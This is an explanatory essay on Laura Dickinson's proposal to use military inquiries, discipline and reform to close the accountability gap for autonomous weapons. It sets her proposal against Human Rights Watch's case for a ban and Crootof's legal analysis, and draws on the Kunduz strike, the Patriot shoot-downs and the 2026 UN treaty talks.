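# Laura A. Dickinson's Position in the Debate over Accountability for Autonomous Weapons

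## The accountability gap and the case for a ban

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) describes a hypothetical naval weapon, armed with torpedoes, that patrols a preset region and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. If nobody intended this or knowingly risked it, a criminal court may be unable to convict anyone. Lawyers use the term "accountability gap" for cases where an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and the law can hold no person liable for it.

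Laura A. Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that people debating the accountability gap overlook how militaries and governments can investigate, discipline people, and reform their own institutions without a criminal trial. She calls this administrative accountability.

A more drastic answer is to ban the weapons. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that the accountability gap is itself a reason for a ban.

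### The weapons and the law

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. If a sailor had picked out the cruise ship on a screen and the torpedo had then homed in on it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, and a court could examine the sailor's choice. Crootof also distinguishes autonomous weapons from landmines and trip-wire guns, which react to a preset trigger. An autonomous weapon gathers information from its surroundings and calculates how to act on it. Crootof concedes that this distinction is hard to draw.

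Whether such weapons exist yet depends partly on the definition. Crootof wrote in 2016 that several states, including China, Russia and the United States, already had them. Human Rights Watch used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for those without meaningful human control. It held in 2015 that these did not exist, and counted missile defenses such as Israel's Iron Dome as precursors. News coverage from 2026 is still uncertain on the question. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, while NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are semi-autonomous and, for now, remotely controlled by humans.

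International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. Under its rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from military targets. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians outweighs the expected military advantage. Civilian deaths therefore do not prove a breach on their own, since an attack on a real warship may lawfully kill some bystanders. Crootof asks who is accountable for a serious violation, such as an attack on a cruise ship carrying only holidaymakers.

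A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a court can punish an individual, usually only if that individual acted willfully. Lawyers generally take "willfully" to cover both intent and recklessness. An officer who programs the naval weapon to attack cruise ships, wanting to sink them, acts with intent. An officer who knows from sea trials that the weapon often mistakes liners for troopships, but releases it across a busy shipping lane anyway, is reckless, because the officer accepts the risk of sinking a liner without wanting to sink one. An officer who is unaware of the risk because they never opened the trial report, which any careful officer would have read, is merely negligent, and ordinary negligence is not enough for a war crime.

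The officers who acted with intent or recklessness are the easy cases. The weapon's autonomy does not protect them, because they had the guilty state of mind and used the weapon to act on it. Crootof's hard case is a serious violation by an autonomous weapon where no human acted intentionally or recklessly. Current criminal law treats the officer who neglected the trial report the same as the officer who read everything, tested everything and was still surprised, although the two behaved rather differently.

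Crootof expects hard cases to be unavoidable if militaries keep fielding these weapons, because the software is complex, runs in complicated environments, and can malfunction or be tampered with. More advanced versions may also learn in the field. Reading the code afterwards may not settle who was at fault. According to earlier work on military robots that Crootof cites, teams write programs of millions of lines, no member knows the whole program, and its parts can interact in ways nobody tested. International criminal law developed on the presumption that serious violations happen only when a human wills them, but the cruise ship example contradicts this.

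A second body of law, the law of state responsibility, does not require a guilty individual. Under it, a state is responsible for its breaches of international law and must make reparation for them. This law does not distinguish between civil and criminal responsibility, and states have long been responsible for violations that members of their armed forces commit. The state whose navy launched the weapon could therefore owe reparation for the cruise ship even if every officer involved were innocent.

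### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Reduced to its premises, the 2015 report's argument runs as follows.

1. Accountability for unlawful killing must be personal: it must fall on a particular human being or company, deter others, and condemn what was done.
2. Criminal law would reach almost nobody who makes or uses an autonomous weapon.
3. Civil law would also reach almost nobody, and where it did it would compensate the victims without condemning anyone.
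4. Reforming the law would not cure this.
5. States should therefore ban the weapons.

Much of the argument depends on the demand that accountability be personal. Human Rights Watch defends this demand partly by appealing to the purposes of punishment. People who expect punishment weigh it before they act, and punishing an offender shows victims that their lives and rights counted. Naming the person most closely responsible also keeps blame from spreading to a whole people, since collective blame can feed revenge. Compensation has value, but Human Rights Watch does not accept it as a substitute.

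The rest of the defense relies on two legal obligations. The Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute grave breaches, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. The duty to prosecute gives the argument limited support because it covers acts such as willfully targeting civilians or launching an attack knowing that it would be disproportionate. In the hard case nobody did either, so there is no grave breach, and a state that prosecutes nobody has not broken this duty. The right to a remedy also covers violations that are not crimes, but remedies include investigation and civil redress as well as prosecution, so this right cannot show that someone must be punished every time.

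The report argues that a weapon cannot be criminally liable because it has no intentions and so lacks the state of mind that a crime requires. International courts generally try only human beings, and even if states changed that rule, a machine could not suffer a punishment or learn from it. The people involved would mostly escape liability because they did not intend or foresee what the weapon did. Human Rights Watch holds that someone who deploys the weapon is directly responsible only if that person meant to commit a crime with it. Even then, a prosecutor might struggle to prove who gave the fatal instruction, since the operator and programmers could blame each other. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but this helps little, chiefly because a machine cannot commit a crime.

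This account of direct responsibility focuses on intent and barely covers recklessness. On Crootof's reading of "willfully", the officer who knew about the troopship problem and took the risk is also guilty. On that reading, there are more easy cases than the report suggests, but the hard case does not change.

In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch (2015) said that "the more common situation" would be one in which a commander could not foresee an unlawful attack or could not stop it. This was a prediction about weapons that, in the organization's own view, nobody had yet built. It is plausible, because few commanders want to massacre civilians, but the report could not support it with a count of incidents. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, argued in the same release that calling such killings an "accident" or a "glitch" would trivialize them. Her argument concerns how the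 deaths would look to the bereaved, and it holds whether the cases are common or rare.

The report argues that civil law would not close the gap either. Lawsuits would be slow, expensive and dependent on experts. In the United States, which the report uses as its example because it is friendly to litigation, immunities protect the military and its contractors from most suits. A plaintiff who got past the immunities would still have to show that the weapon was defective. The cruise passengers' families could prove that the torpedo hit the wrong ship, but this alone would not prove a production flaw, since the weapon might have worked as designed in a situation its makers had not planned for.

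The legislative reform that Human Rights Watch considers most seriously is strict liability, meaning liability for harm without proof of intent, recklessness or negligence. It objects that strict liability would only compensate victims, without a court finding anyone at fault or condemning them. This objection is decisive only for a reader who already accepts that accountability must be personal and must condemn. It is much weaker for someone who mainly wants the families paid and the weapon withdrawn from service.

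### Whether the gap is "unbridgeable"

The report describes a gap that readers often call "unbridgeable", but most of its text is more careful. It refers to hurdles and obstacles, finds it "likely" that the humans involved would escape liability, and says that commanders would do so "in most cases". It also acknowledges that a person who deployed an autonomous weapon in order to commit a crime could be convicted. A few passages come closer to the "unbridgeable" reading. The report states that command responsibility "would never be available" where these weapons are involved, and it calls the immunities of the US military and its contractors an "almost insurmountable hurdle".

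Human Rights Watch's largest concession is that responsibility for the weapon's unlawful acts could be assigned "relatively easily to the user state". It adds that state responsibility may lead a country to change its conduct, but sets the matter aside because the report's subject is personal accountability. Applied to the cruise ship, its claim is that some state would probably owe reparation for the sinking, but probably no person or company would be punished for it or made to pay. This is a serious complaint, but it is much narrower than the claim that nobody would answer for the dead, and it leaves room for both Crootof's proposal about states and Dickinson's wider notion of accountability.

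### From the gap to a ban

Even a wide gap in personal accountability does not show that the weapon itself is unlawful. Crootof objects that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether an individual can be held accountable for its use. Customary law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury or suffering, and before fielding a new weapon a state must review whether its forces can use it lawfully. Under these tests, a reviewer would ask whether the naval weapon can tell warships from liners, but would have no reason to ask whom a court could convict if it mistook one for the other.

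The objection seems right about present law, but it does not refute the report, which calls for a new treaty. In 1995, states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them widely. Human Rights Watch also does not base its case for a ban on accountability alone. Docherty said that the gap "adds to the legal, moral, and technological case" for one. The dispute is therefore about policy, mostly whether a ban would work better than regulation.

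Crootof thinks a successful ban is unlikely and might even do harm, because the weapons combine distance, accuracy and lethality and may turn out to be more humane in battle than humans. She compares them to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which accidentally injured many people. Courts responded by developing tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which let the dangerous activity continue but made someone pay for the damage.

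Some advocates of regulation would permit autonomous weapons only in places or for purposes where civilians are unlikely to be at risk. Human Rights Watch replies that such limits do not last. It cites cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Their defenders said that a military could lawfully drop them on a target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible militaries later used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch also argues that once militaries have autonomous weapons, repressive governments and armed groups could acquire them and remove any restrictions programmed into them. A ban would be simpler to enforce, it says, because possession would already be a violation, and the resulting stigma might influence even states outside the treaty. A ban would also avoid the accountability problem, which would arise with every use that regulation permitted.

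In Crootof's example, a cruise ship sails into a preset stretch of sea patrolled by a weapon designed to attack only warships. A regulator might approve a weapon with roughly these limits, so the example supports the doubts about narrow exceptions raised in the report. It does not settle the choice between regulation and a ban, because leading naval powers that refused to join a ban could still deploy the same weapon.

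### Accountability in the treaty talks

The two organizations still argue from the accountability gap, but with a different emphasis. Their latest joint report, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), measures autonomous weapons against human rights law, which applies to policing as well as to war. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* summarizes that work and states that the gap these "black-box" systems create would infringe the right to a remedy after an attack. This right is a firmer legal basis for the argument than the duty to prosecute, because a victim can have a right to a remedy when nobody has committed a crime. However, a state that investigates and pays compensation also has a better answer to this argument.

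The demand has changed as well. In 2015 the two organizations wanted states to prohibit the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's overview page *Killer Robots*, the coalition to which the organization belongs now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. If a treaty only restricts some of these weapons, they remain lawful within limits, and by the 2015 reasoning somebody still has to work out who is responsible when one of them attacks the wrong target.

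States have discussed such a treaty under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Arab News reported that the members agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. In November they met in Geneva for a review conference to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority of the members in favour of a binding instrument at the halfway point.

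They did not get a mandate for one. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, Russia had objected and got that phrase removed and "negotiate" changed to "elaborate". The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose rules may be binding or optional, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference,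 welcomed a "significant step forward", according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). One campaigner told NPR that it was a "nothing burger". Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over any binding rule made in this forum, which follows directly from the consensus rule.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that under the existing rules the commander "remains accountable" for making sure that force is lawful, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. *Mind the Gap* does not deny that commanders have this duty. The difficulty arises when a commander fulfills it, launches the naval weapon after every reasonable check, and learns about the cruise ship the next morning. The experts' report is not due until 2028. Until states agree on something more specific, the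 existing law of war crimes and state responsibility would govern such a case, along with any action the navy chose to take.

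## Dickinson's case for administrative accountability

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dickinson (2018) argues that a military's own inquiries should be taken seriously, along with the discipline and reforms that can follow them. If a navy's weapon sank a cruise ship, for example, the navy would probably open an inquiry long before any court took up the case.

Dickinson argues that administrative accountability can reach cases where prosecutors cannot prove intent, that governments have already used it, and that it may sometimes be the only option in practice. She does not offer it as a replacement for prosecution, and she says it is no panacea.

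### Mashaw's six questions

Dickinson thinks much of the dispute comes from people demanding "accountability" without defining it. She uses a checklist from Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, to compare a criminal trial with what happens inside a government.

| Question | Criminal trial | Administrative accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Usually an individual | An individual, a unit, an agency or a body working with the government |
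| To whom? | The state and its people | Often the public, sometimes the victims |
| For what? | A crime | A suspected violation, criminal or not |
| By what process? | A trial with strict procedures | Anything from a committee report to a hearing much like a trial |
| By what standard? | Usually proof of intent | Broader and more flexible standards |
| With what effect? | Prison, sometimes a fine | Reprimand, demotion, dismissal or loss of pay; changes to rules and practices |

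The first row matters most in the cruise ship case. A criminal court has nothing more to do if it finds no individual guilty, but an inquiry could go on to examine the office that approved the sea trials or the school that trained the crew, and the navy could then change how that office or school works. The checklist still does not cover the weapon itself because, as Dickinson observes, it can cause the harm but does not clearly qualify as a "who".

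A drawback of this wider notion is that if the answer to "who?" is a procurement office, the passengers' families have no person to blame. Human Rights Watch raised this objection in 2015. Mashaw's questions make the disagreement easier to state, but they give no reason to accept a better training course as an adequate response to the deaths.

### The duty to suppress lesser breaches

Dickinson also argues that international law may require some administrative response. States must prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, also obliges them to take measures for "the suppression of all acts contrary to the provisions" of the treaty, even when those acts are not grave breaches. The Red Cross commentary on the Convention applies this duty to every breach and mentions administrative and disciplinary measures as ways to comply. Dickinson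 reads the clause together with the general duty to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them.

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, is more specific. It obliges states to require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches and, where appropriate, to start "disciplinary or penal action" against violators. The article does not distinguish war crimes from lesser violations. The United States has not joined the Protocol, though Dickinson notes that many of its provisions arguably bind every state as customary law.

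Crootof quotes a Red Cross commentary that supports the same reading, describing culpable negligence as punishable "at least by disciplinary sanctions". On this view, the navy should discipline the officer who never opened the report on the weapon's sea trials, even though that officer is not a war criminal.

Dickinson is right to word her conclusion cautiously. She admits the treaties leave the form of the response open, so a state might comply with a short internal inquiry and a warning letter. Article 87 also concerns breaches by "subordinates or other persons" under a commander's control, and the naval weapon is neither, so the duty to discipline applies to no one if every human did the job properly.

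### Investigation and discipline in the United States

Dickinson wrote in 2018 that Pentagon policy required the armed forces to report and investigate any "possible, suspected, or alleged violation" of the law of war for which there was credible information, and to take corrective action where appropriate. Torpedoing a cruise ship would easily meet that test.

Most cases begin with a commander's inquiry. The commander in whose area the incident happened reviews the reasonably available evidence to see whether the allegation is credible. In the Army, an investigation under Army Regulation 15-6 may follow. A commander, usually of a battalion or larger unit, appoints an officer who had no part in the incident. That officer can work informally from sworn statements and routine reports, and then recommends corrective action, a criminal investigation or no action. If credible allegations of a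 war crime emerge at any point, the case goes to prosecutors. The other services, including the Navy, have their own rules.

Short of a court-martial, a commander can counsel or reprimand people, and the services can reassign them, bar them from reenlisting, discharge them or make them pay for losses they caused through negligence. Non-judicial punishment under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, is harsher and can include custody, extra duties, a lower rank and forfeited pay, all without a trial. Inspectors general can also investigate, and expert panels set up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act can study the causes and recommend changes.

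Canada has summary investigations and boards of inquiry, Britain has service inquiries, and Australia has a graded series of inquiries. All are meant mainly to find facts. The most formal Australian inquiries can compel witnesses and generally sit in public.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

Dickinson's main example is an American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which she acknowledges did not involve autonomous weapons. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital, killing 24 patients, 14 staff members and 4 caretakers. The crew had meant to hit a nearby building that insurgents controlled.

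Emily Drake (2021), in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reconstructs how this happened. The gunship left 69 minutes early, before its crew had received the no-strike list that included the hospital. Its system then directed it to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye and settled on a building that looked like the target. Ground troops who could not see the building confirmed the choice. Senior officers had the no-strike list and received the hospital's coordinates, but did not compare the two. The hospital's staff alerted the US military during the strike, which lasted 29 minutes.

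General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed General William Hickman to investigate under Regulation 15-6. According to Dickinson, the investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but that nobody had committed a war crime. The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, with measures ranging from removal from command to retraining, but none faced criminal charges. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter also ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training before deployment and command systems.

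The case resembles the failures that people expect from autonomous weapons, since many small errors by people and equipment added up to a massacre that nobody intended. Drake even classifies the AC-130 as semi-autonomous. But people chose and confirmed this target, and some of them were careless. The officers who failed to check the list had broken protocol, so the military had grounds to discipline them, whereas in Crootof's hard case there may be no such lapse.

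Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticized the Kunduz investigation for being closed. Dickinson reports that he would have preferred a court of inquiry, a more formal body that the military code already provides for. It could have heard classified evidence in private and much of the rest in public. Fidell also wanted someone outside the chain of command to decide whether to hold a court-martial. His worry about independence had some basis, since Campbell had chosen the investigator and approved the report on a strike by forces under his own command. Dickinson treats Fidell as an ally who wants to improve administrative accountability. This is a fair reading of his proposal for a court of inquiry, but his proposal about courts-martial concerns prosecution.

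### The Patriot shoot-downs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are ground-based defenses against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes. In the first incident, the system mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, the operator accepted the identification, and the plane's crew died. Less than two weeks later, another battery picked up a false track of a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operators readied the launchers without realizing that the system would then fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

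Dickinson writes that Brigadier General David Edgington investigated these incidents for US Central Command and found that a fighter pilot had rushed "his decision to bomb". She says he also found that nobody had acted criminally, negligently or recklessly, and recommended no discipline. These findings cannot be about the Patriot incidents, because a Patriot battery has no pilot and drops no bombs. The newspaper story she cites has "Botched Attack" in its headline, and the inquiry it describes appears to concern an air strike. Drake repeats the finding that nobody was even negligent, but cites Dickinson for it, so this is not independent support.

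In the Patriot investigations that Drake describes, the Army cleared the lieutenant who had ordered the first launch. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a standing Pentagon advisory panel, reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. One part of the system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, and exercises had shown problems before the war. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major system actions. Another assessment traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, engineers, testers and trainers had made years earlier.

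These findings support Dickinson's case better than the one she cites, because the panel could turn them into recommendations, while a prosecutor could have done little with them. She says the report led to significant reforms, though she does not list them. However, the Army had already tried a quick reform between the two incidents. According to Drake, it ordered batteries to stay on standby and to use manual mode against radar-homing missiles. The order for manual mode did not cover ballistic missiles, and the second battery fired at what it had identified as a ballistic missile.

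Drake also describes an earlier Patriot failure that shows what can happen when a military explains its own accident. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Army officials first called the failure a freak accident and said the Scud had broken up before impact, but it had hit a barracks intact. The system's tracking error grew the longer it ran, and Israel had sent the Army data on the problem two weeks before the attack. The soldiers' families could not get more information. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress rather than the Pentagon, explained the error in a 1992 report.

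Friendly fire and missed interceptions do not normally violate international humanitarian law. The Patriot cases are evidence that institutions can learn from failures of automated weapons, sometimes slowly, but they are weak evidence of how a military would treat the civilian victims of such a failure.

### Discipline without fault

Human Rights Watch demands that accountability be personal and condemn the wrong, which implies that a reprimand is not enough. Dickinson does not address that premise directly, but she does respond to a *New York Times* report that the punishments over Kunduz were unlikely to satisfy human rights groups. She replies that administrative sanctions have significant consequences for the people who receive them, and that the article did not mention Carter's reforms.

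This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing happened after Kunduz, but a less convincing reply to Human Rights Watch. A reprimand assigns blame, but if it stays in a personnel file, the bereaved never learn who was blamed or for what. Fidell's open hearings would do more to meet the group's objection than heavier penalties imposed in private.

Crootof also illustrates the limits of condemnation with the case of Henry Wirz, a Confederate captain hanged after the American Civil War over conditions in a prison camp. She argues that if Wirz had truly done his best with what he had, branding him a war criminal was unjust and made criminal law less legitimate. By the same reasoning, it would be unjust to condemn the naval officer who ran every test and was still surprised by what happened.

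Dickinson recommends administrative accountability partly because many harms from autonomous weapons will not result "even from negligence". This makes sense if she means institutional reform, but disciplining an individual who was not even careless is much harder to justify.

Suppose the inquiry into the cruise ship finds that an officer ignored the trial report. The navy can reprimand, demote or discharge that officer. If everyone took reasonable care, it might still relieve the captain of command. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, describes a professional doctrine under which a commander answers for all aspects of a unit's training, organization and discipline. But removal on that ground alone would not show that the captain had done anything wrong. The navy could also make reforms, such as withdrawing the weapon, testing it against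 more kinds of ship, or keeping it away from shipping lanes. These reforms might save another ship, but none of the measures on Dickinson's list would compensate the families of those aboard the cruise ship.

Private companies further complicate administrative accountability. In a companion chapter, *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018), Dickinson describes how contractors build, test, maintain and sometimes help operate such systems. Lockheed Martin, for instance, had served for forty years as the engineering agent for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. The navy can change the contract if a contractor's software is faulty, but it has no power to demote the programmer responsible.

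Dickinson concedes several weaknesses herself. Officials have wide discretion over whether to investigate and what to do afterwards, and their independence may be open to question. Some proceedings are secret, and the sheer number of procedures is confusing. She proposes these changes:

- The Pentagon should issue a directive on accountability for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, explaining which incidents fall under international humanitarian law.
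- It should specify when individuals deserve sanctions and which procedure applies, and the services should harmonize their rules.
- It should clarify when civilians and when the military should work out reforms, and how the two processes fit together.
- Investigations should become more independent and more transparent.
- States could discuss common administrative standards in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

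### American policy since 2018

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons does not ban lethal, fully autonomous systems, although Dickinson described it as a "temporary ban" on them. West explains that the directive requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care", and requires the systems to let them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who meets these conditions may deploy a weapon that chooses its own targets. The Pentagon updated the directive in 2023.

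The directive's definition was still in use in July 2026, when JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quoted it and counted equipment already in the field among the weapons it covers. Dickinson had expected full autonomy to be years or decades away. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which would make it hard to write the accountability directive Dickinson wanted. The need for such a directive has grown because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command.

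The government has dismantled much of the work that a system like Dickinson's would depend on. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a program called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which was meant to bring deeper planning and risk analysis to attacks. The Trump administration ended it in 2025 and also fired inspectors general, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Turse (2026) found, in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Ending the program did not abolish commander's inquiries, which have a separate basis in military rules. But investigators need records, and people who know how to read them, to find out whether a weapon has made the same mistake before.

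Some checks remain. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Lawmakers complained that Hegseth had "defunded, impeded" civilian protection, and they warned of a possible breach of the law (Rose, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*, 2026). By August, it seemed the criticism might bring back part of the program. Even so, the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

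These events bear on one of Dickinson's more hopeful arguments, that administrative procedures would create a group of experts inside government who would adopt the law's values and spread them. There is some evidence that this happened. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers advised Hegseth to keep the program, but he ended it. Dickinson had warned that everything depends on officials' willingness to act, and this dependence now looks like the most serious weakness in her proposal.

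### Reception

Other scholars have taken little notice of the proposal, with the main exception of Drake. She discusses administrative accountability under its own heading, as one of the suggested ways to close the gap, and judges these alternatives unsatisfactory. She concludes that states should stop exploring autonomous weapons until someone can define the point at which the loss of responsibility outweighs the military benefit. Dickinson does not appear to have published anything further on the subject.

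Others have put forward similar ideas without naming Dickinson. West calls the accountability gap "overblown" and wants military units to have procedures to report, investigate and punish misuse of AI. West wrote to support a working group on accountability, led by Canada and Portugal, which grew out of a non-binding declaration that 54 states had endorsed by 2024. This is close to the international discussion that Dickinson had in mind. West's bibliography lists another chapter from the book that contains Dickinson's, but not hers. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* proposes asking whether a technology will increase or reduce the degree to which anyone in an organization answers for harm. Like Mashaw's questions, this moves the debate away from the lone human operator.

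Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* proposes a more demanding version. It calls for independent investigators with binding access to the evidence, modeled on international aviation rules, and for militaries to disclose their algorithms in reviews after a strike. In the cruise ship case, independent investigators would run the inquiry instead of the navy that sank the ship, but the navy would have to agree to this beforehand.

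## Criminal liability of commanders and developers

If the navy's inquiry into the cruise ship found credible signs of a war crime, American military rules would require the case to go to prosecutors. Depending on the evidence, prosecutors might charge the crew that released the weapon, the commander who ordered the patrol, or the engineers who wrote the software. Direct liability covers people who commit, plan or order a war crime. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control.

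### Direct liability

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence, such as the death of the passengers, if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Crootof considers each possible defendant. The person who releases the weapon is liable only if they intended civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and went ahead. A commander is directly liable for ordering an improper use. Programmers, designers and manufacturers are liable only if they willfully contributed to the crime, for instance by adding liners to the list of targets. In the hard case, nobody did any of these things, so all of these charges would fail. Comparing the weapon to a rogue soldier instead of a tool,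 as some lawyers do, does not help the prosecution, because a commander is directly liable for a rogue soldier's crime only if they ordered it or contributed to it.

Developers are especially hard to hold criminally liable. War crimes require an armed conflict, but a programmer may have finished the work in peacetime, years before any war began, and may have written only a small part of the code. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, whom Crootof cites on this subject, have analyzed the obstacles to holding developers directly liable. Human Rights Watch's worry that programmers and operators would blame each other is less serious because, as Crootof points out, courts regularly determine who did what.

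The reckless officer, who knew that the weapon mistook liners for troopships and released it anyway, may be a harder case than Crootof suggests. She treats Article 30 as one version of the rule that war crimes must be willful, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia counted recklessness as willful. In the 2025 blog post *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani reads the article as excluding recklessness and says the International Criminal Court confirmed this in the case of the Congolese rebel Germain Katanga. The wording favors Zamani, since an officer who accepts that the weapon may sink a liner is not aware that it will. The international court might therefore have to acquit this officer, though a national court with a wider standard could convict.

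### Command responsibility

The modern doctrine of command responsibility goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for his troops' atrocities although no direct evidence linked him to them. Later courts rejected strict liability for commanders but accepted that a commander can be guilty of an omission. According to Crootof, tribunals now tend to require something like gross negligence, though scholars disagree about this. The doctrine looks promising for autonomous weapons because gross negligence is a lower standard than intent or recklessness, but a prosecutor must prove four elements, and each raises difficulties when applied to these weapons.

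**A subordinate's crime.** The subordinate must have committed a complete criminal offense, whether or not anyone has charged them with it. The naval weapon has no state of mind, so its attack on the liner is not a crime, and command responsibility fails when the weapon is the only "subordinate". The doctrine can still apply when a human subordinate uses the weapon to commit a crime. If a sailor secretly reprograms it to sink liners, and the captain finds out and lets the patrol continue, the captain is liable in the ordinary way. Human Rights Watch therefore goes too far in ruling out command responsibility altogether.

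A commander would have actual knowledge of an attack in advance only if the weapon reported its target before firing. Crootof adds that a commander who saw an unlawful attack coming and let it happen could be directly liable anyway. The more likely question is whether the commander had reason to know. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a commander had received information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Without such information, failing to find out is not enough to make a commander liable.

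Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. Suppose that a month before the sinking, another copy of the naval weapon had fired at a ferry and missed. A fault in one copy of a program is a good reason to suspect every other copy, so notice might be easier to prove than it would be with human sailors, where one sailor's crime reveals little about the rest of the crew. But Crootof sensibly adds that knowing autonomous weapons are unpredictable in general cannot be enough, because commanders also know that any human soldier might commit a crime.

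**Power to prevent or punish.** Punishing a weapon is pointless, so a commander could only try to prevent the attack. That may be impossible if the weapon attacks faster than a person can react or is out of contact. Human Rights Watch also expects that judges who know little about robotics would hesitate to reject a commander's claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

A commander must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime, and formal authority alone does not suffice. Crootof argues that requiring "meaningful human control" over every weapon, which some people propose as a solution to this problem, would identify the person in charge without showing that this person did anything criminal. An operator could make an informed decision about a well-tested weapon and still be surprised by the result.

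The commander who hears about the ferry and leaves the weapon at sea knows of the danger and could have prevented the sinking by recalling the weapon, but no subordinate has committed the crime that command responsibility requires. A prosecutor would do better to charge this commander directly with recklessness. Marco Sassòli, whom Crootof cites, similarly argues that holding a commander responsible for an autonomous weapon is closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility.

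### Ohlin's comparison with a bureaucracy

Jens David Ohlin, another legal scholar, proposes a solution to the problem of the missing crime. As Dickinson summarizes his argument, command responsibility and related doctrines emerged from the Nuremberg trials, which dealt with harm done through a bureaucracy. The critical element was the leader's control over the bureaucracy, whether or not the subordinates inside it had criminal intent. Ohlin compares an autonomous weapon to this "bureaucratic machine" and its freedom to choose targets to the discretion of officials. A commander who effectively controls the weapon and has reason to know what it may do could then be guilty even though the weapon has no intent.

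Dickinson replies that effective control over a bureaucracy does not translate easily to these weapons. Humans can lose meaningful control of even semi-autonomous systems, as the Patriot incidents showed. She adds that Ohlin himself requires at least recklessness and admits that this concept is unclear in current law. Applying it to an autonomous weapon may be difficult.

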